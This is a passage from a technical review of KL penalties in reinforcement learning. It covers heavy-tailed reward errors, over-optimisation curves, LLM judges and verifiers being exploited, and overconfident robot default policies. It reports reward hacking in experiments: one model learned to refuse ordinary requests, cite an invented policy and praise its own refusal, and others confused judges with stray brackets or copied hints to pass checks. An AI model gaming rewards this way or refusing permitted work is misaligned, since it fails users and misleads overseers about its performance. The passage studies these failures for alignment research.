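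This is good evidence that one nonsense string is a poor way to exploit Starling. It is weaker evidence about exploits in general, because the search optimised for score rather than score per nat. A fluent text that the reward model overrated might have a log-probability of −100 instead of −1,340. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but that they saw heavier upper tails when they trained a model specifically to exploit a reward model.

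### Bounded rewards and what training finds

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to bound the reward. If rewards span a range R, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in expected proxy reward to R√(KL/2), which goes to zero as the divergence does. A language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and its distribution is heavy-tailed up to that point.

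A designer can also clip the reward. Researchers often do this with Atari games, limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping is riskier when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderate one.

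Another reply is that the theorem proves only that bad policies exist, which doesn't mean training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues agree. They expect that with a fixed β, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, and the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. The agent then has a fixed number of nats of divergence to divide between writing better answers and occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward error. Once the errors are large enough, using nats for the exploit raises the proxy reward more than using them for better answers.

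A commenter on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a LessWrong post about the same theorems, points out that an agent can usually learn to produce extreme outputs only if some of them appear in training, where engineers could spot them as outliers. The post had called it "impossible" to tell such an agent from the default by watching its actions, and its authors changed the word to "difficult" after this comment. They remain concerned about future training methods that work well in situations the agent never met, or that hide what the agent tried.

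The table supports the commenter for the most extreme policies. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance under the default will probably never appear in a run of ten million samples, so training has nothing to reinforce. But an agent can reach an extreme output gradually if each small step towards it earns more reward. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training Pythia 1B with a heavy-tailed reward error that grew with the number of times a response contained the word "the". They adjusted the penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, but they did not clip it.

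They also simulated choosing the best of N samples, for N up to 65,536, with errors independent of the true rewards. When the error was normally distributed, the true reward rose steadily with N. In five of the six combinations with a moderately heavy-tailed error, the true reward rose at first, then began to decline after roughly 100 to 1,000 samples.

### Small average error and large regret

Even a bounded reward that is accurate on average can lead to a bad policy. Engineers usually train and test a reward model on outputs from the default, so they know its average error there. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the default, and let regret be the true reward an agent loses compared with some better policy. The coverage C of the better policy is the ratio of an output's probability under that policy to its probability under the default, averaged over the better policy's outputs.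 For example, a 1% quantilizer has a coverage of 100.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any method of choosing outputs with a reward model, and any coverage C of at least 16 that the default allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least ¼ε√C, where ε is the reward model's average error on the default's outputs. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000, the regret is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The default produces the relevant outputs so rarely that the reward model can be completely wrong about them and still have an average error of 0.01.

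The danger that reward errors pose to a KL-penalised agent depends on β and on the default's probability for the overrated output. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the default does. The reward's root-mean-square error on the optimal policy's outputs is therefore at most ε · e^(1/(2β)), where ε is the same error on the default's outputs. If that product is small, the reward is reliable on the agent's outputs. Otherwise the penalty may fail to keep the agent's behaviour acceptable, and it certainly fails if some bad output has a default probability p and a proxy advantage well above β ln(1/p).

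Suppose a chatbot's default policy gives a useless reply once in 10,000 times. Ordinary replies have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. Useless replies have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01, which would look excellent in a test. The last column of the table uses a modified penalty.

| β | Useless replies, KL penalty | Average true reward, KL penalty | Useless replies, KL plus chi-squared |
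|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.499 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.493 | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.09% |
| 0.025 | 99.998% | 0.00001 | 0.18% |

The proxy advantage is 0.5, so the agent gives useless replies half the time when β = 0.5/ln(10,000), or about 0.054. If β is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, most of the agent's replies go from harmless to useless, although the reward model and its test result have not changed.

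Improving the reward model does help if β stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) compares the optimal policy for a flawed reward with the optimal policy for the true one. If both rewards are bounded, the loss in true reward is at most the product of ε, the standard deviation of the true reward, and a constant that depends on β. In the chatbot example at β = 0.05, if the overrated reply occurs once in a million times instead of once in 10,000, ε falls to 0.001 and the agent gives useless replies 2.2% of the time instead of 69%. A smaller β requires a more accurate reward model, and in the worst case the required accuracy grows exponentially with 1/β.

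Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the models' errors average to zero on every output. Averaging therefore helps with random errors from individual training runs. It does not remove errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward a confident tone learned from the same labellers.

### Penalties that grow faster with the probability ratio

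KL divergence is weak against rare errors because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1 under the default. The optimal policy can then make an output at most 1 + R/β times as likely as under the default, up to a constant factor, instead of exp(R/β) times. In the chatbot example at β = 0.05, the useless reply becomes about nine times as likely instead of thousands of times. The 2025 paper on best-of-N sampling proves that a chi-squared penalty with a well-chosen β keeps regret within a constant factor of the unavoidable ¼ε√C.

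Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which equals KL divergence at order 1 and gives large ratios more weight at higher orders. Across the four policies in the heavy-tail table, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 11.5, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

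They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a reward made heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, and scored the results with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the scores rose and then collapsed as the agent moved away from the default. With a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, the scores usually rose and levelled off. All runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

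These penalties depend on the probability ratio, not on whether the reward is correct. If the rare reply in the chatbot example deserved its score of 1, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.05 would still limit it to 0.09% of replies, while the KL penalty would let the agent use it 69% of the time.

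## Experiments on language models trained with flawed rewards

The chatbot example assumed that the true reward and the exact optimum were known. Researchers who train real language models know neither, and paying people to grade every answer throughout training would cost too much. They usually have a strong model grade answers instead, train a weaker model to imitate its grades, and use the weaker model as the proxy reward.

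### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human labellers, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and measured the true reward with the gold model.

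As the language model moved away from its default policy, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward was close to

gain = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes at ln d = a/b − 1, and the gain is back to zero at ln d = a/b. Between those two points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows by e², or about 7.4. A model that does best at 10 nats is therefore no better than its default at 74 nats.

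Many papers use the term "reward hacking" for any fall in true reward from its peak. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, hacking starts only when the true reward drops below the default policy's, which in this example happens beyond 74 nats.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward, so the penalty did little more than stopping training early would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Even if it holds generally, a penalty that keeps the agent at a divergence of 10 nats instead of 74 is useful, though stopping training at 10 nats would work as well. With either method, the designer has to know the divergence at which the true reward peaks.

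### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a judge, a language model that grades answers, in place of a reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-model design with judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which marked answers from 0 to 9. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its marks. They then trained three language models against these judges using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

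Every language model trained against a judge that marks without reasoning first eventually hacked it. Most reached the top mark of 9 from the training judge while their marks from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's marks peaked higher and fell later, but the hacking still occurred. The 14-billion-parameter judge had looked reliable beforehand because its agreement score with the gold judge was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Giving it marking guidelines that the gold judge wrote for each prompt raised agreement to 0.90, but the language models still hacked it.

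Liu and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would help, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at all of them. They write that the language models reached high marks from the training judge when the weight was "larger than 0.01", but a heavier penalty should make high marks harder to reach, so "smaller" may be the intended word. If so, the heavier penalties limited the proxy reward but still did not protect the true reward.

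This is evidence against the penalty over a hundredfold range of weights, but even the largest weight may be weak. GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. At a weight of 0.1, an answer scoring one standard deviation above average can offset the penalty for 10 nats of divergence. The penalty also weakens relative to the score during training, because answers to the same prompt become more alike and the division magnifies the differences that remain. If the standard deviation shrinks from 1 mark to 0.1, the penalty at a weight of 0.1 goes from being equivalent to 0.1 marks per nat to 0.01. A weight of 1 or a KL budget might have given a different result.

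When the judges used in training reasoned before marking, the language models' marks from the gold judge rose quickly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented policy forbidding the request, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high marks, and so did GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% for creative writing on that benchmark, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The gold judge, which supplies the "true reward" in this design, is itself a model, so training can exploit its errors too.

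A default chatbot almost never cites an invented rule to refuse a request for an essay about good habits, so a KL penalty should strongly discourage this strategy. But the runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty.

### Where the penalty helped

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers training toward policies whose score changes little when their weights change slightly. The paper proposes replacing the penalty, but it also contains the strongest results in the penalty's favour. The researchers trained language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on three kinds of reward. For instruction-following, the reward model was trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference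 answers. For school maths problems, the reward came either from a small judge that could see the correct answer or from a program that checked for that answer.

| Task and model size | Default | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
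| Maths with a judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths with a program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with a program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The fifth row is the best case for the penalty. With the penalty, the model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 1.9%, which is reward hacking even by the strict definition. In similar runs, the smaller model had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

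A rough calculation suggests why. The judge's mark was worth up to 2 points and β was 0.05, so an error worth the full 2 points could offset the penalty for diverging from the default by 40 nats. If the default is right 37.5% of the time, always answering correctly means diverging by only about 1 nat, whereas producing a long string of odd symbols can easily mean diverging by more than 40. The penalty works well when the exploit is far less likely under the default than the desired behaviour is.

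The instruction-following results are also evidence against the idea that a penalty only imitates early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points over training without one. They had tried several values of β for each model size, so this was a fair test of the penalty. Gradient regularisation did better still, though only slightly at 1.5 billion parameters. When they repeated the whole process with three random seeds, it beat the penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points.

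The maths results are less informative about how the KL penalty compares with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues reused β = 0.05 from the instruction-following runs instead of tuning it for maths. With the checking program, the penalty cut the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, which shows that this value was a poor choice for the task. A smaller β might have avoided the loss. The strength of gradient regularisation was also untuned, but that method had a higher learning rate, which suited it.

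How the software computes the penalty also matters. Ackermann and colleagues put the standard GRPO estimate in the loss, and Shah and colleagues showed that this does not give the gradient of the intended penalty. For each sampled token the estimate is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π0/π. Its gradient is (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π, which averages to −Σ π0 · ∇ln π over the agent's own tokens. That is the gradient of KL(π0‖π) at each token, the swapped order that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used for driving. A penalty in this order does little to deter rare actions, so these experiments may understate what a penalty in the usual order can do against rare exploits.

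### Why flat optima may mean accurate rewards

Gradient regularisation relies on the assumption that similar answers deserve similar rewards. If a reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. An agent that exploits such an error is on a narrow peak, where a small change to its answer greatly lowers the score. On a flat optimum, small changes barely affect the score, so this kind of error is less likely to explain why the score is high.

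Ackermann and colleagues make part of this argument precise. A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer by applying the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the difference between their scores. Suppose that among random pairs of the agent's answers, a fraction P are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most t, yet their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than t. The reward model's average prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

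2 · ( σ(K) − σ(t) )² · P.

With t = 0.1, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.037 nats per comparison. For scale, random guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats.

To find flatter optima, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again. It then adjusts the real update using the difference between the two gradients, which shows how fast the slope is changing. The method does not use the default policy. In the maths runs with a judge, the gradient grew as hacking began, as expected from the argument.

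The proof shows that sharp peaks imply errors, but flat regions can also be wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour one that is. The proof linking flat optima to fewer sharp pairs also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give an extreme counterexample in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If a program accepts every answer, the expected reward is constant and its gradient is zero, so gradient regularisation changes nothing even if half the answers are wrong. In one of their small simulated tasks, the agent's rate of hacking rose despite gradient regularisation.

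### Fixed, falling and reset penalties

A designer can keep the penalty but change it during training. A reference reset replaces the default policy with a copy of the current agent every few hundred steps. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed penalty on summarising Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often this reward model preferred each trained model's summary to a reference summary.

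| Model | Default | Fixed default, constant β | Default reset during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, a reset is equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the optimal policy is proportional to π0 · exp(k·r/β), which is also the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06.

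Ackermann and colleagues ran this comparison with the smaller Pythia model. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy reward, but the run with resets had much higher true reward. No fixed value of β matched the resets at any divergence they measured. They also tried keeping the original default and reducing the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds. This did better than a constant β but not as well as resets, so keeping β constant explains only part of the gap between the fixed penalty and resets.

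Their explanation is that resets lead training to flatter optima. At the start of each round, the gradient grew quickly along with the reward. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model's error on the agent's answers fell. The next round started from a region where the reward model was more accurate, and the renewed penalty kept the agent near it. On the instruction-following task, resets beat the fixed penalty at only one of the three model sizes, scoring 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the fixed penalty.

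Resets also weaken the safety argument, because each one lowers the KL penalty for repeating an exploit the agent has already learned, as updating the co-trained default did in the on-ramp example. After several resets, the agent may be close to its current default but far from any behaviour that people have checked. Higher true reward on summaries does not remove this problem, because the gold model's score reflects only the errors it can detect.

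### Training with automatic checkers

When a program can check the answers to a task, developers often do without a judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests. An answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. A verifier has no preferences for a model to exploit, but it can still accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

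Moya and colleagues analyse how such errors grow. Let p be the probability that an answer passes the verifier and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is p · (1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward does not discourage a rise in q, because wrong answers that pass earn as much as correct ones. If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%, accuracy falls from 42% to 36%.

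In one experiment, a language model had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

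The exact optimum under a KL penalty would have been much better, though still poor, because it preserves the relative probabilities that the default policy gives to passing answers. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mixture on every prompt, correct answers and copied hints would remain equally common, and accuracy would approach 50% as β fell.

Moya and colleagues prove that the penalty limits how far the agent moves from the default, but not in which direction. Under idealised training that starts at the default, the penalised score never falls, so the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the default's pass rate. By Pinsker's inequality, this also limits how much the rate of hacking can change. If the default's pass rate is 60%, guaranteeing a change of less than 10 percentage points requires a β of about 20. The optimal policy's pass rate would then be only 61%, so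 the agent would learn almost nothing. The penalty limits decreases in hacking too, so if the default hacks often, a strong penalty keeps the agent hacking often.

They also prove that no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee less hacking without losing correct answers. Suppose two answers both pass the verifier, but only the first is correct in one world and only the second is correct in another. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so training proceeds identically, and any change that removes the wrong answer in one world removes the correct answer in the other. This also holds with a KL penalty if the default policy is the same in both worlds.

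In practice, the default policy can differ between the two worlds. A default trained on honest solutions would favour the first answer in one world and the second in the other, so it carries information about correctness that the verifier lacks. The proof doesn't rule out using that information, but it does mean that the penalty can be no better a guide to correctness than the default is.

Moya and colleagues audit passing answers to find out whether they are really correct. Their method uses the audited answers to lower the probability of hacks without slowing the rise in the pass rate. In the digit task, it raised accuracy to 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

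### When training removes hacks without help

Preserving the default policy's mix of correct and incorrect passing answers can also do harm. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was about 44%, and on average 12.8% of its passing answers were wrong.

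When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the verifier accepts "17" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Training on those 63 makes "17" less likely on every problem, including the one where it earns a reward. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the hack rate no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

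A KL penalty with β = 0.3 removed this benefit. The share of wrong passes stayed at the default's level, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. As β shrinks, the exact optimum's accuracy approaches about 87.2%, the share of the default's passing answers that are correct, so a smaller β could recover about 5 of the 16 lost percentage points. The rest of the loss comes from the penalty itself, because at any strength its optimum keeps wrong answers that ordinary training would have removed.

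The result reverses when all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer, because no problem then trains the model against that answer. With the learning rate that Li and colleagues selected, the share of wrong passes averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points. With plain gradient descent, every passing answer was wrong and accuracy fell to zero. The penalised optimum would hold the share at 12.8%, which is far better than what training reached.

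Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that each removed the same number of wrong passes. At the higher learning rate, removing the one error that all the problems shared left accuracy 38 points higher than removing errors that each affected a single problem. The toy model has only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted its wrong answers, so the numbers will not transfer to large models. But before designers choose a penalty, they can check whether the verifier's mistakes are ones that the default policy already makes across many problems.

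## Unfamiliar states where the default policy is overconfident

A KL penalty uses the default policy's probabilities in every state the agent reaches, but cloning trains that policy only on recorded states. Suppose the recorded drivers all stay in their lanes. During reinforcement learning, the agent tries something new and ends up on the hard shoulder, facing a barrier. The default policy still outputs a steering angle and a spread around it. No recording shows what a careful driver would do there, so both numbers depend on how the neural network happens to extrapolate. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the states a model learned from and the states it is later used in.

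In unfamiliar states, neural networks that control robots often give nearly all their probability to one arbitrary action. A default policy can also fail in these states by spreading its probability too widely.

### Variance that shrinks away from the data

Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as steering angles. A common default policy uses a neural network that takes the state and outputs the mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 of a normal (Gaussian) distribution over actions. Engineers fit the network by maximum likelihood, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. In states near the demonstrations, σ0 reflects how much the demonstrators' actions varied. In states far from the demonstrations, σ0 should be large, because there is no data to show which action is right.

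Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, cloned a policy from 25 demonstrations of a simulated five-fingered hand opening a door. The policy's variance, σ0², was small along the demonstrated trajectories and almost zero away from them, where it kept falling as training went on. They attribute this to the training objective, which uses the network's limited capacity to fit the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the distribution wide elsewhere.

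*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes the same problem: the usual Gaussian policies have undefined behaviour in states outside the training data, and typically collapse to the limits of the action range. A car, for example, might turn its steering wheel as far as it goes.

Not every robot policy behaves this way. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied SmolVLA, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Before they added demonstrations for seven of its ten tasks, its sampled actions spread more widely on those seven. But the spread didn't reliably indicate how many demonstrations the policy had for each task. The correlation between the two was 0.64 at first, and only 0.21 once every task had some demonstrations.

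### How a small variance strengthens the penalty

For a single action dimension, the KL divergence of an agent with mean μ and standard deviation σ from the default is

KL = ln(σ0/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ0)² ] / (2σ0²) − 1/2.

If the agent has the same spread as the default, the divergence reduces to (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²). Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and the agent's mean differs from the default's by 0.2. The divergence is then 2 nats if σ0 is 0.1 and 200 nats if σ0 is 0.01.

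Training responds to the slope of the penalty. In the gradient that updates the agent, the default contributes a pull toward its mean of

β · (a − μ0)/σ0².

When the two policies' mean actions are 0.2 apart, the penalty's gradient is 20β if σ0 is 0.1 and 2,000β if σ0 is 0.01. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit as the default policy's variance approaches zero, so the penalty can make training unstable as well as restrict the agent too much.

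If an action's long-run value rises by g for each unit of steering, the optimal policy is proportional to the default multiplied by exp(g·a/β), where a is the steering action. This moves the default's mean by gσ0²/β, where σ0 is its standard deviation, and leaves its spread unchanged. With g and β both equal to 1, the mean moves by 0.01 when σ0 is 0.1 and by 0.0001 when σ0 is 0.01.

The penalty is therefore strictest where the default has the least connection to the people it imitates. On the hard shoulder, the default might steer into the barrier with a σ0 of 0.01. An agent that copied it would have a divergence of zero, while one that steered away could have a divergence of hundreds of nats. Closeness to the default in such a state is no evidence of closeness to a careful driver. The earlier limits on rare events don't help, because they start from the default's own probability of hitting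 the barrier, which is now close to 1. The penalty also doesn't keep the agent out of unfamiliar states, since an agent that copies the default there incurs no penalty.

Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of the default policy's variance on simulated locomotion tasks. They took the default's mean actions from a policy that achieved 60% of optimal performance, then fixed the default's variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients grew enormously, and the agents' rewards stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. The mean was the same in every run, so the variance must have caused the difference.

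If the default policy's variance were equally small everywhere, a designer could largely offset it by reducing β. In practice the variance collapses unevenly, which is harder to correct. If σ0 is 0.1 near the demonstrations and 0.01 away from them, a β that suits the familiar states makes the penalty a hundred times too strong in the unfamiliar ones.

### Gaussian-process defaults

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural default with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from a state's similarity to recorded examples. A function called a kernel, k(s, s′), measures the similarity. If S is the set of demonstrated states and K holds the similarities among them, the variance at a new state s is

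σ0²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, S) · K⁻¹ · k(S, s).

The first term is the variance before the model has any data. The second is the reduction from similar demonstrations, and it goes to zero far from all of them. The variance therefore returns to its starting value in unfamiliar states.

With one demonstration and a common kernel, exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). Here d is the distance between two states, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The table repeats the two calculations above with β = 1.

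| Distance from the demonstration | Default's σ0 | KL divergence for a gap of 0.2 (nats) | Agent's shift when value rises by 1 per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1ℓ | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1ℓ | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 3ℓ | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Near the demonstration, the KL penalty keeps the agent acting much like the demonstrator. Three length scales away, the penalty for the same departure is a hundredth as large, and a modest reward is enough to shift the agent's steering by half its range.

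Agents trained with this default learned to open the door in 90% of attempts within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what the previous best method needed. To test whether the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues gave several defaults the same mean actions, taken from the Gaussian process, and changed only the variance. Agents reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process's variance but at most about 20% with variances from neural networks. The performance of the agents with neural network variances also deteriorated later in training.

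The shared mean could open the door about 80% of the time by itself, so the agents with neural variances ended up far worse than the policy the penalty was pulling them toward. That looks more like unstable training than an overly strong penalty.

The neural variances in that test included two standard ways of estimating uncertainty. An ensemble trains several networks and counts their disagreement as extra variance. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how much its output changes. Neither was enough for the door task, although both did well on a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations.

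Setting a minimum variance wasn't enough either. All the maximum-likelihood and ensemble defaults already had a minimum of about 0.01. This limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the agent toward a poor mean in states where the default has no data. Rudner and colleagues also tried rewarding the default for varied actions during cloning. This made the collapse less severe, but the variance remained higher near the data than away from it. They also tried a Laplace default, which has heavier tails and a pull that grows as 1/σ0 instead of 1/σ0², but agents trained with it learned nothing useful on the door task.

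Gaussian processes need a lot of computation with large datasets. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training on the running task took 47 seconds instead of 12. Rudner and colleagues worked with compact descriptions of the robot's state and left image inputs to later research.

The same idea is simpler when actions are discrete. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, point out that ordinary cloning gives too much probability to the few actions in its data. If a state appears n times in the recordings and an action is taken m of those times, cloning gives that action a probability of m/n. Averaging over all the demonstrators who could have produced the data, with no initial preference among them, gives (m + 1)/(n + A) instead, where A is the number of possible actions.

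Suppose a car has four possible actions, and both drivers recorded in some state braked. Ordinary cloning gives swerving zero probability, so an agent that ever swerves there has an infinite KL divergence from the cloned policy. The averaged version gives swerving a probability of 1/6, so an agent that always swerves has a divergence of 1.8 nats. If 200 drivers had all braked, the divergence would be 5.3 nats. The penalty is therefore strong only when a lot of data supports it.

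For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate uncertainty with an ensemble and add noise that matches this uncertainty to the recorded actions before cloning. The policy then spreads probability over more actions where demonstrations are sparse. It still trains only on recorded states, so nothing guarantees that it will do the same in states that no demonstration reached. They used their policies as starting points for reinforcement learning and did not test them as defaults in a KL penalty.

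### What replaces the default's guess

Weakening the penalty in states the data doesn't cover lets the agent learn there, but it also removes the restraint on its behaviour. The door-opening task is a favourable test of this approach because its reward was exactly what the designers wanted. Suppose instead that the car on the hard shoulder is rewarded for speed as a proxy for good driving. An overconfident default might keep it on a course into the barrier, while a Gaussian process default would leave it almost free to speed along the shoulder past the queue. A careful driver would probably do neither, but the default has no data from which to learn that.

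In unfamiliar states, changing the default policy's variance only changes how much the reward counts relative to an uninformed guess. A designer who trusts the reward should loosen the penalty in these states, but there is less reason to do so if reward hacking is a concern, because often nobody has checked the reward there either.

Several recent methods vary the penalty from state to state, mostly to speed up learning. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) trains a separate penalty coefficient for each state to measure confidence in the policy there, and anneals the coefficients during online training. Where the coefficient is low, the agent relies more on its own estimates of long-run value.

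Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight the penalty on each token by how certain the default policy is. They trained a small language model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. The model tended to fail at a few critical tokens, where it treated a number as shorter than it was. Because it was less certain there, the weighted penalty let it correct those tokens, and it clearly outperformed a model trained with the standard penalty. But the method does not help where the default is confidently wrong, because the full penalty still applies, and Vassoyan and colleagues say that their method does not address overconfidence.

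Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained physical robots while a person stood by to take over. Their method requires the robot to stay close to the operators' average action where operators act consistently, and relaxes the requirement where they vary. For example, operators picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time but varied in how they hung it on a small hook. The trained robot completed the whole task without help in every test. A comparison method that only imitated the operators fell to 40% success during training as it learned from more of their clumsy attempts.

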